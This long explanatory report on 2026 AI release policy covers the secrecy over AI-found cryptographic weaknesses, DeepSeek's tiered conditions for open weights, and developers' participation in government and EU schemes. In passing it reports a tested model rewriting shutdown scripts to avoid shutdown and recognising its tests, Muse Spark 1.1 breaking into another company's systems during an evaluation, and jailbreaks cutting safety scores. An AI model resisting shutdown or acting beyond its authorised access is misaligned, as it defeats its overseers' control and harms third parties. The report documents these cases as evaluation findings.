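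Musk has partly explained xAI's absence. Some versions of the statement listed SpaceX, a name that some sources use for xAI, and Musk wrote that he had been busy and "missed the request to include SpaceX". If so, the company failed to answer an invitation in time rather than refusing it. Musk's other remarks were about the danger to encryption. He wrote that bitcoin was safe "for now" and, on 4 December, that there was "no immediate risk". Meta doesn't appear to have commented, and there is no public evidence that anyone asked it to sign.

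### What Anthropic and OpenAI restricted

Only Anthropic and OpenAI made the statement of 5 December. It contains four measures, and outsiders can check very little of any of them.

| Measure | What it restricts | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access to the findings | Knowledge of the weaknesses | Almost nothing, unless the findings leak |
| Withholding methods and exact discovery timelines | Knowledge of how the models found them | Whether either company has published them |
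| Tightening security around the most capable models | Presumably, theft and unauthorised use of whole models | Almost nothing |
| Adding safeguards to commercial and internal models | Help with new attacks on widely used cryptography | Whether the commercial models refuse |

None of these four measures requires a developer to withhold a whole model from customers. If Heron, the invented model, had found such a weakness, its developer could follow all four and still sell Heron to everyone immediately, as long as Heron had safeguards against helping with attacks on encryption. The joint statement doesn't extend Anthropic's own pause in general releases to OpenAI.

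The fourth measure comes closest to a restricted rollout, because it limits what customers can get from a model. It also covers internal models. But both companies intend to keep testing what their models can do against cryptography, so some of their researchers will presumably need versions that don't refuse. The companies haven't said who qualifies for one, or whether outside cryptographers could apply, as security teams can under the trusted access programmes.

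Tighter security matters because someone who stole one of the models might be able to find the weaknesses again without seeing the research. To Thema Online's *Συναγερμός για την ασφάλεια του Διαδικτύου* noted that the statement followed a Financial Times report on gaps in how both companies protect their models from state-sponsored spies. The companies didn't say what they had changed.

They also set no end date. It would make sense to publish once nobody depends on the weak methods, but organisations will reach that point years apart. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems off them in the first half of 2027, and to finish critical systems earlier. Cloudflare has brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. US and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031, and the European Union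 wants to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030. Daniel Gardham, who lectures on secure systems at the University of Surrey, thought 2035 might be soon enough for a small bakery.

Even then, messages that spies had already recorded would still use the old encryption, so the companies could justify keeping the findings secret for a decade or more. Prince seems to expect a shorter period, since he wrote that there was time "before any potential techniques are released".

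The companies did not name an outside party to check the new safeguards. US officials know about the findings, so they could best judge whether the safeguards cover the right things, but there is no sign that they have agreed to inspect them. The embedded evaluators that both companies promised in September could also inspect the safeguards if the companies asked them to. Members of the public can only ask Claude or ChatGPT for help with an attack and see whether it refuses, which wouldn't show how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

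Anthropic and OpenAI urged everyone to follow the NSA's advice on encryption, but did not publicly invite other developers to adopt their restrictions. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed on 2 December but not on 5 December, which does not show that they declined to restrict anything. A developer that doesn't know the findings can't withhold them, but it could add similar safeguards to its own models without joining anything.

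If OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weaknesses, each has a reason to want the other to keep quiet. Anthropic's silence, for example, would protect very little if OpenAI published its methods. But neither company publicly promised the other that it would keep quiet. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* relays Axios' view that the statement was meant to calm fears and coordinate what the companies say about cybersecurity. The text of the statement fits that view. The companies clearly coordinated the announcement, but they may have decided on the restrictions separately.

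### Whether to withhold the findings

Security researchers often tell the people affected by a flaw before they tell the public, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. In October an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main bitcoin software, and the developers released patches before the details came out, according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*. A weakness in the mathematics of a widely used cryptographic method is harder to handle this way, because no single vendor can patch it and every organisation that uses the method has to switch to another. Early publication could do more damage than with an ordinary bug, but waiting for everyone to be ready takes much longer.

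Anthropic's lattice papers are an example of a short delay. The company showed its findings to outside cryptographers and the US government in November and published the papers on the 30th. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, released its assessment the same day. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, defended this process and wished commentators had waited for it to finish.

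The secret leaked after Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted only a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title on 29 November. People can guess a short text and check whether it produces the same hash, and someone had the title by 7:10 the next morning, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Anthropic and OpenAI now have to keep a more sensitive secret for longer, and at least the government and Cloudflare already know something about it.

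Some critics object to the secrecy itself. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wanted the researchers to publish openly and complained that people were now trying to "work their way higher up the leak chain". The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed Anthropic and others who had kept the lattice result secret for causing unnecessary panic. His argument is reasonable for that result, which had no practical consequences, but weaker for the December findings, which worried the NSA enough to issue a warning. Vague warnings also do harm, though. Bitcoin fell 10 percent in the 24 hours around the eight companies' statement, and investors couldn't tell whether the weaknesses affected it.

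Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of the review group, made a more useful objection on 20 November, before either company had confirmed anything. He argued that when outsiders don't know how well AI can attack common cryptographic methods, they can't tell which to trust and may abandon sound ones. He asked AI developers to publish their failed attacks and to give academic cryptographers their strongest models, with enough computing time to test them. The review group later similarly asked developers to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had put into each.

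Failed attacks are informative because cryptographers trust a method largely because of its record. If a very capable model spends a month trying to break a method and fails, that is some evidence that the method is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI made the same point when they wrote that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. But *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) points out that the companies aren't sharing all the details, and outsiders can hardly trust a system more because of failed attacks they never heard about.

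Outsiders can't confirm the weaknesses either, and no independent cryptographer has publicly vouched for the December findings. Checking an attack can take longer than developing it. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude took about a week to develop an attack on a weakened research version of AES, another common encryption method. Two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the attack was correct.

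The companies could meet much of Peikert's request without publishing a working method. They could list the systems that withstood attack and roughly estimate the resources needed to attack the others. This would help attackers a little by showing them where to look, but anyone who read the 5 December statement already knows there is something to find, and Prince has told them which methods to worry about.

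Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, who also belongs to the review group, thought many claims about AI breaking encryption were exaggerated. He still wanted researchers to test existing systems with frontier models before malicious actors did, according to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If adversaries will make these discoveries anyway, secrecy can only delay them, so her view is a good reason to keep testing but not to withhold the results.

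The companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs." Two developers found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could probably do the same once it had a comparable model. That developer might be in a country whose government would rather use the weaknesses than warn anyone about them. Withholding the methods still seems right for now, because it gives organisations time to change their encryption, but it will have achieved little if they don't use that time. The new safeguards on commercial models can stop Claude and ChatGPT from helping an attacker, but not an equally capable open-weight model from another developer.

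## DeepSeek's conditions for withholding open-weight models

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became known for models that anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy that sets conditions for releasing future models this way, which its most capable ones could fail. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) noted that DeepSeek has not closed any particular model. A model that fails the conditions could still be available through the company's website and its API, the connection that other companies' software uses. The policy is still a change from July, when DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that even the most powerful models would be open, according to Russian accounts quoted in АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*.

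### Why downloads are hard to stage

A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, even if it turns out to be dangerous. People found out only after the release of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The original download eventually disappeared, but copies still circulate widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

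Downloading a model also removes some of its safeguards. A developer's filters run on its own servers, so they don't come with the weights. The downloaded model still refuses what it was trained to refuse, but a user can retrain it until it stops.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) indicates how much the filters matter. DeepSeek paid for the study, but Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation, designed and ran the tests and says DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. External guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but someone who downloads the model doesn't get that protection. Concordia tested the model through an API, so its figures probably understate what an attacker could do by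 retraining a downloaded copy.

A developer of open models can therefore stage a release only before it publishes the weights. It can start with its own testers, then let outsiders use the model on its servers, and publish if nothing goes badly wrong. Defenders get a head start during the hosted period, much as Glasswing partners did with Mythos Preview. But the developer may learn less from that period than it hopes, because it sees only how people use a filtered model, and an attacker can wait until the weights are available.

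Giving the weights to a few chosen users is riskier than giving them accounts, because any user can pass the files on. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later.

### Three levels in four risk areas

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of human control over a model. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest model that people can already download and with the leading closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers. If the new model scores *c*, the best open model *o* and the best closed model *f*, the levels are

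$$\text{L1: } c < o \qquad \text{L2: } o \le c < f \qquad \text{L3: } c \ge f$$

The news article *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what DeepSeek must do at each level before it publishes the weights:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do first |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Complete its standard safety assessment |
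| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analyse the risk against its red lines, reduce it, consider a phased release and get approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Show and record a safety margin below the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

DeepSeek's red line is the point at which it considers a risk unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can postpone the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

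Reports differ on how strict the L3 rule is. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek "may" stop a release that lacks a margin. 程 (2026) uses 不得 ("must not") in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The stricter reading is probably right, since several other accounts agree with it. The difference matters less because DeepSeek itself decides whether the margin exists.

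DeepSeek must test every model it wants to publish, including L1 models, without the online service's filters. This is probably the most useful part of the policy, because the tested model is closer to what a downloader would have. Press accounts don't mention tests on a copy retrained to stop refusing requests, which would be closer still.

Hosting a model and publishing its weights also need separate approvals. DeepSeek could, for example, put a model on its website in March, watch how people use it, and decide in June whether to release the weights. At L2, DeepSeek has to consider a staged release like this but doesn't have to carry one out.

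### Two invented models

Wren and Kestrel are fictional DeepSeek models. The table lists their scores on a 100-point test in each area. A higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | Wren | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 55 (L1) | 82 (L3) |
| Chemical and biological threats | 50 | 70 | 45 (L1) | 48 (L1) |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 75 | 68 (L2) | 50 (L1) |
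| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 35 (L1) | 38 (L1) |

Wren is less capable than the leading closed model in every area. But it is slightly better at manipulation than any model people can already download, so it needs a red-line analysis and the ethics committee's approval. The committee could ask for changes or let DeepSeek publish Wren the next day.

DeepSeek assesses each area separately, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports. Kestrel's hacking score is therefore enough to stop publication unless DeepSeek documents a safety margin, even though Kestrel's overall average of 54.5 is far below the closed models' 71.25.

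DeepSeek picks the tests and the models it compares its own with, so its judgement affects the result before anyone discusses a margin. On a different hacking test, Kestrel might score 78 against a closed model's 80, which would make Kestrel L2.

The margin is even more open to interpretation. Suppose DeepSeek's red line for cyberattacks is a model that can take over a hospital's network without human help, which takes eight steps, and Kestrel completes six when tested without filters. One evaluator could call the two missing steps a comfortable margin, while another could point out that a moderately skilled criminal would do them by hand. The policy doesn't settle which evaluator is right, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits.

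DeepSeek could also train Kestrel to be worse at hacking. If its score fell to 70, Kestrel would be an L2 model, and DeepSeek could publish it with the committee's approval.

The committee has at least seven members from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It can also invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the staff who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases, which should make it harder to pressure evaluators into giving a favorable score. But the people who approve releases include executives and product staff, who have commercial reasons to want them.

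The model card that comes with each release must list the risks DeepSeek evaluated and explain why it published the model. But DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish the full analysis of an L3 model's margin, so in Kestrel's case outsiders might never learn about the two missing steps.

### When another developer publishes first

Suppose DeepSeek holds Kestrel back in January. By June the best closed model scores 95 on the hacking test, and another developer has published an open model that scores 84. Kestrel is now L1 even though it has not changed, so DeepSeek could publish it without asking the committee.

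This is reasonable because Kestrel adds little to what attackers can do if they can already download something better. But if every open-weight developer followed the same rule, the least cautious one would largely determine what the others could publish. Even under the weaker requirements, DeepSeek can refuse to release an L1 model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

Meta and the French developer Mistral also released open-weight models in 2026 (Muse Glimmer and Mistral Large 4). Neither company has to follow DeepSeek's policy, and the US early-access framework reportedly excludes open models. If one of their models became the strongest open model in a risk area, DeepSeek's policy would restrict it less in that area. Meta's safety framework of February 2025 depended less on what rivals had released. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta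 was to keep it internal until the company had reduced that risk. Like DeepSeek, Meta would judge the risk itself.

DeepSeek's policy would probably have made little difference to V4 Pro 0813, the model Concordia tested. Concordia found its dangerous capabilities weaker than those of the best open and closed models in every risk area, so it would have been classed as L1 in each. For example, the model could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

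In tests, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia advised caution about such results because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Concordia also found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or act covertly for long, so its resistance to shutdown was probably not dangerous yet.

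DeepSeek's policy distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of deception, which a model may be capable of but not inclined towards. DeepSeek tests for both. But the three levels depend on ability, so a weak model that often resists shutdown would be L1 for loss of control. DeepSeek would withhold that model only if it noticed the problem in its standard assessment and judged it serious enough.

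### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI

Before DeepSeek announced its policy, Alibaba and Tencent had released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to Actualno. For an open model, this has an advantage over a filter because the reduction is part of the model that users download. However, defenders lose those abilities too, and a user with enough data and computing power might be able to train some of them back.

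Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the models that Concordia AI compared with V4 Pro. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or Z.AI's GLM 5.2, and so must not have considered any of them an unacceptable risk. This inference is reasonable, but it is better evidence of the government's tolerance for risk than of how carefully Moonshot tested its model.

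Chinese developers have rarely published safety test results. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6 percent, or about 31, of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. The companies may have tested more models without publishing the results. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek ran such evaluations internally. But Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the documents DeepSeek released with its V3.2 model that December.

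DeepSeek's promise to explain its risk assessment in every model card is a clear improvement on that record, and it will be easy to check when the next model comes out.

The Chinese authorities have also become more concerned about these risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a non-binding safety framework from the country's main AI standards body that responded to the spread of open models and covered chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026 the same body published a third version, in which it warned that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. Actualno treats DeepSeek's policy as a direct result of this shift. The timing fits that explanation, although DeepSeek may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers. The Trump administration has floated a ban on Chinese open-weight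 models, according to KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*.

### The case for open release

People who favour open weights see benefits in them, including for safety. DeepSeek argues that outsiders can inspect an open model's behaviour, researchers and companies can build on it, and security teams can run it on their own machines and develop new safety tools. A hospital can use an open model without sending patient records to anyone. Liang told investors that he saw no advantage in closed models, according to АиФ.

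Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open-source AI would help prevent a small number of companies from controlling the technology. He also argued that if AI was widely available, large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep smaller malicious groups in check.

Events in 2026 gave supporters of open weights better examples. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and US export controls in June led it to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. No government could have caused such a shutdown of a model that users had already downloaded.

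Researchers can study a model without its weights being public, which weakens the argument from scrutiny. Concordia used an API to do most of what an outside evaluator would want to do. But DeepSeek had invited Concordia, and a developer that disliked the results could refuse the next evaluator. Open weights let critics test a model without permission. A developer that withholds them could preserve some of this independent scrutiny by giving academics and safety organisations full access, as long as it doesn't choose only friendly ones.

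DeepSeek's policy is also partly compatible with wider access. Most people who download a model want help with code, translation or documents, and an L1 model may do these things well. The policy disadvantages users who need a top model and can't send their data to DeepSeek's servers. A European hospital, for example, might have to use an older model, even if DeepSeek withheld the new one only because of its hacking ability.

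The argument about power is harder to answer. If DeepSeek and its rivals keep their strongest models on their own servers, a few companies and the governments that oversee them will decide who can use the most capable systems. Publishing the weights prevents that, but it permanently gives criminals the same capabilities. Zuckerberg's reply about large institutions works better for a major bank, which can probably afford to run a model all day to search for its weaknesses, than for a regional hospital, which often takes months to install a patch that already exists. In July 2025 Zuckerberg himself wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

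DeepSeek presents its policy as a way to manage the risks without giving up openness, and says the question is usually how to release a model and under what conditions. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* likewise treats openness as a matter of degree. A delay could be a reasonable compromise for a model like Kestrel. DeepSeek could offer Kestrel through its servers for six months, help software companies repair the flaws the model finds, and then publish the weights. But the policy sets no maximum delay, so DeepSeek could keep Kestrel on its own servers for as long as it found that profitable.

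## Which developers have joined which scheme

DeepSeek wrote its own release policy and can change it without anyone else's agreement. Other developers have also joined widely varying combinations of schemes run by a government or the EU. Of the twelve developers in the table below, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have both restricted their own models and taken part, at least reportedly, in all four outside schemes.

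Three of those schemes are American: the CAISI testing agreements, the early-access framework that officials showed to companies in August, and the White House Accord. The fourth is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary rules that helps developers comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, includes an official list of signatories, so this scheme's membership is the easiest to check.

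It is harder to say which developers have a policy of restricting their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly do. Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cybersecurity partners in September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Meta planned in April to offer its model Muse Spark to selected partners in a private preview, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*. However, companies also run private previews for purely commercial reasons. xAI's August 2025 safety framework allows for a version of its model Grok that only trusted parties, partners and government agencies could use in full.

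Meta had no agreement with CAISI as of 24 June, when *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) reported that officials wanted to review the company's models.

In the table, "not known" means there is no public evidence that the developer joined and no public explanation of why it didn't. The organisers of the American schemes don't seem to have published lists of the companies they invited, so "not invited" doesn't appear in the table.

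| Developer | Own restricted rollout | CAISI agreement | August framework | White House Accord | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and date, unless a cell gives another | Developers' own announcements, 2025 and 2026 | NIST, May 2026 | Nolan, August 2026 | CNA, December 2026 | European Commission, September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes, through Daybreak | Joined in August 2024, according to MeriTalk | Reportedly joined | Joined | Joined |
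| Anthropic | Yes, through Glasswing and later programmes | Joined in August 2024, according to MeriTalk | Reportedly joined | Joined | Joined |
| Google | Yes, through Fairwind, according to Business Today | Joined | Reportedly joined | Joined | Joined |
| Meta | Planned for Muse Spark, according to Open Magazine | Not joined by 24 June, according to Moon; not known since | Reportedly joined | Joined | Refused in July 2025 |
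| xAI | Allowed by its framework; use not known | Joined | Not known | Joined | Joined the safety chapter only |
| Microsoft | Not known | Joined | Briefed, according to Forlini; not known whether it joined | Not known | Joined |
| Amazon | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Joined |
| Nvidia | Not known | Not known | Reportedly joined | Joined | Not known |
| Mistral | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Joined |
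| DeepSeek | Yes, for downloadable weights | Not known | Open models not eligible | Not known | Not known |
| Alibaba | Not known | Not known | Open models not eligible | Not known | Not known |
| Moonshot AI | Not known | Not known | Open models not eligible | Not known | Not known |

Only one cell records a refusal. "Reportedly joined" rests mainly on Nolan's account of the August briefing.

Membership is also a poor guide to how well a developer gets on with the organiser. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits over that dispute were still open in May, when CAISI announced that Anthropic had renegotiated its testing agreement.

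### What the EU code asks for

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not it signs the code. Signing gives a developer an accepted way to show that it complies. The Commission says this means less administrative work and more legal certainty than proving compliance by other methods. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the code creates no binding obligations of its own.

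The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every developer of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is for the few whose models pose "systemic risk". Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

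Under the safety chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them before releasing a model. If the risk is too high, the signatory has to reduce it before going ahead. The measures in the chapter include restricting or cancelling the release, or withdrawing a model already on sale.

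The chapter also lists staged access as an example of a safeguard. A developer can limit its API to vetted users, widen access as monitoring shows how people use the model, or withhold the weights from download at first. None of the American schemes in the table describes a restricted rollout so directly. The August framework involves selected partners, but only after a government review, and the Accord doesn't mention access.

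Even so, staged access is only an example. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, has signed the safety chapter. It could decide that the risk is unacceptable and give Heron only to forty vetted organisations, or decide that its filters are good enough and sell Heron to everyone. Either way, it would have to explain its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

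The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2026 for new models and 2027 for those already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, plus xAI. The Commission's page gives no reason for the drop, but the large companies that Kroet named, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, are all still listed.

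### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". A group of European businesses had asked the Commission to delay the Act, and Kaplan said he shared their concern that overreach would slow the development and use of frontier models in Europe.

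The code's text contradicts Kaplan's point about scope, since it states that the code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. But a company could reasonably worry about how officials will use it. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers that haven't signed to show how their own measures meet the Act, for example by comparing them with the code, and warns that these developers may get more requests for information. Using the code as a standard of comparison puts some pressure on all developers, including those that haven't signed.

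Kaplan's refusal is good evidence of what Meta thought about European regulation in 2025. He did not object to staged access, so the refusal is poor evidence of what Meta thinks about restricted rollouts.

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions overreach. The company thereby accepted the one chapter that mentions staged access and rejected the two that don't.

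Staying out of the code has had modest practical consequences so far. Meta must show by its own methods that it complies with the whole Act. xAI must do so for transparency and copyright, as the Commission notes beside its name. Neither company appears to have been fined for staying out. Because the code is voluntary, the Commission couldn't fine a company merely for that, though it could fine one for breaking the Act.

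### Meta's other positions

When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, Tom's Hardware wrote that "all five major frontier labs" now gave the government early access. The five did not include Meta, which had released Muse Spark a month earlier.

By late June Meta had still not signed an agreement. According to The Next Web (2026), the company's spokesman, Francis Brennan, said that Meta shared the government's goal of "robust and secure frontier AI" and expected to sign one soon. The article also suggested that several rivals had already signed on to the framework in Trump's executive order of 2 June, but the agreements it listed were older than the order, and officials didn't finish the framework until August. So of these two schemes, Meta was missing only from the earlier agreements in June.

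Neither Meta nor CAISI appears to have announced an agreement since then. They may have signed one quietly or stopped pursuing one. Nothing suggests that Meta refused, and in the following months it attended the White House briefing on the August framework and signed the Accord.

In April, Meta kept Muse Spark closed, departing from its earlier preference for open models. AllMind AI's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, a summary of a Meta blog post, reports that Meta updated its safety framework at the same time to cover chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta found no evidence that Muse Spark could act autonomously enough to escape control.

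On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that runs on a computer with a single graphics card. It also said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Meta published no benchmarks to support this. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API and its coding product, and Constantin mentions no programme for vetted users. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered Meta's safeguards for the model. If Muse Wonder is as strong as Meta claims, Meta gave ordinary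 developers a level of capability that Google was still holding back when it launched Argon. But Meta's claim was about coding, financial and legal work, not hacking, so the two models may not carry the same risk.

Meta hasn't said whether it will publish Muse Wonder's weights. Constantin explains that the answer affects what the company owes under the AI Act, because Article 53 excuses genuinely open models from some documentation. That exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, however. A common estimate of the computing operations *C* needed to train a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens is

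$$C \approx 6ND$$

Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters. By this estimate, Meta would have had to train it on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is a lot for a small model, so Glimmer probably falls below the threshold, unless regulators count the computing used for the larger model it learned from. If Muse Wonder really matches the latest ChatGPT and Claude, it is almost certainly above the threshold. Publishing its weights would then save Meta little or no paperwork, and as a non-signatory Meta would have to justify the decision without relying on the code.

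### Meta's delay and its case for openness

In September, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse launch over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He implied in the same remarks that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch* relays a report by 404 Media, a technology news site. According to the report, a few weeks before Meta launched its personal agent, also called Muse, engineers found several flaws in the system meant to isolate each user's copy. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach confidential Meta databases. A source at the company said that security teams had to fix the flaws without delaying the launch, and called the result hasty.

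Both accounts can be true. Meta could have postponed the launch once and then refused to do so again, or Zuckerberg and the source may have been describing different products. The source is anonymous and gave a personal opinion of the repairs. But outside researchers found more security problems after the launch. Even if the model itself was harmless, a staged release that began with a few thousand users would have put fewer people's accounts at risk while researchers looked for flaws.

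Nolan reported in August that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation and made unauthorised changes. Irregular, the security firm running the test, had misconfigured it, which gave the model internet access.

In an August essay, Zuckerberg returned to his argument about power and objected to the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". He could point to a recent example. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

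This is a serious problem for restricted rollouts, because a company under attack can't wait a week for a developer to approve its application. Trusted access can solve this for organisations that apply in advance, but many victims won't know they need it until someone attacks them. Hugging Face managed with a model that was already available, so the example doesn't show that developers should publish the weights of their strongest models.

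Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. Depending on what the directors see, this could go further than the Accord, under which a board committee only receives reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems. But if the directors approve general criteria once a year, managers could still decide that a particular model meets them.

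### xAI and its Grok releases

On paper, xAI has made more commitments about testing than Meta has. It has a CAISI agreement, signed the Accord, and accepted the EU code's safety chapter. It is not known whether xAI took part in the August framework.

xAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 after signing the safety chapter. Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August 2026, and 9to5Mac reported xAI's claim that it was as intelligent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic had each limited access to those models or to their most dangerous abilities, so if the claim was right, xAI had to decide whether to do the same with Grok.

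Nothing xAI signed required it to tell the public what it decided. Model reports under the safety chapter go to the AI Office, CAISI had reportedly paused its public reports, and the Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. xAI could therefore have kept every promise while releasing each version of Grok to everyone on the first day, or broken one without outsiders noticing.

xAI's earlier record is a reason for some doubt. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe their safety tests, and published one about six weeks later. Researchers at rival companies criticised the omission. But the release came before xAI signed the safety chapter or made its agreement with CAISI, so it isn't evidence of how the company behaves under either.

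xAI's own framework could matter more than any of the schemes. It treats access in tiers as something the company intends to use, with full functionality perhaps reserved for trusted parties. That would be a restricted rollout much like OpenAI's. The framework doesn't fix a date or name a capability at which xAI must start.

### Google's route to a restricted rollout

Google began with smaller models, including 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security version of its cheaper Flash line. US officials got 3.5 Flash Cyber before its release. According to ThreatCluster, a security news summary site, the Fairwind programme started on 2 September with Gemini 3.8 and more than 650 partners, including government agencies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. If that partner count is right, Fairwind started with more than ten times as many organisations as Glasswing had in April.

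Fairwind was already running when Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that safely releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach", as quoted in Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google said early testers had used Argon to find a flaw in software that hospitals around the world rely on. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and other advanced models had missed it.

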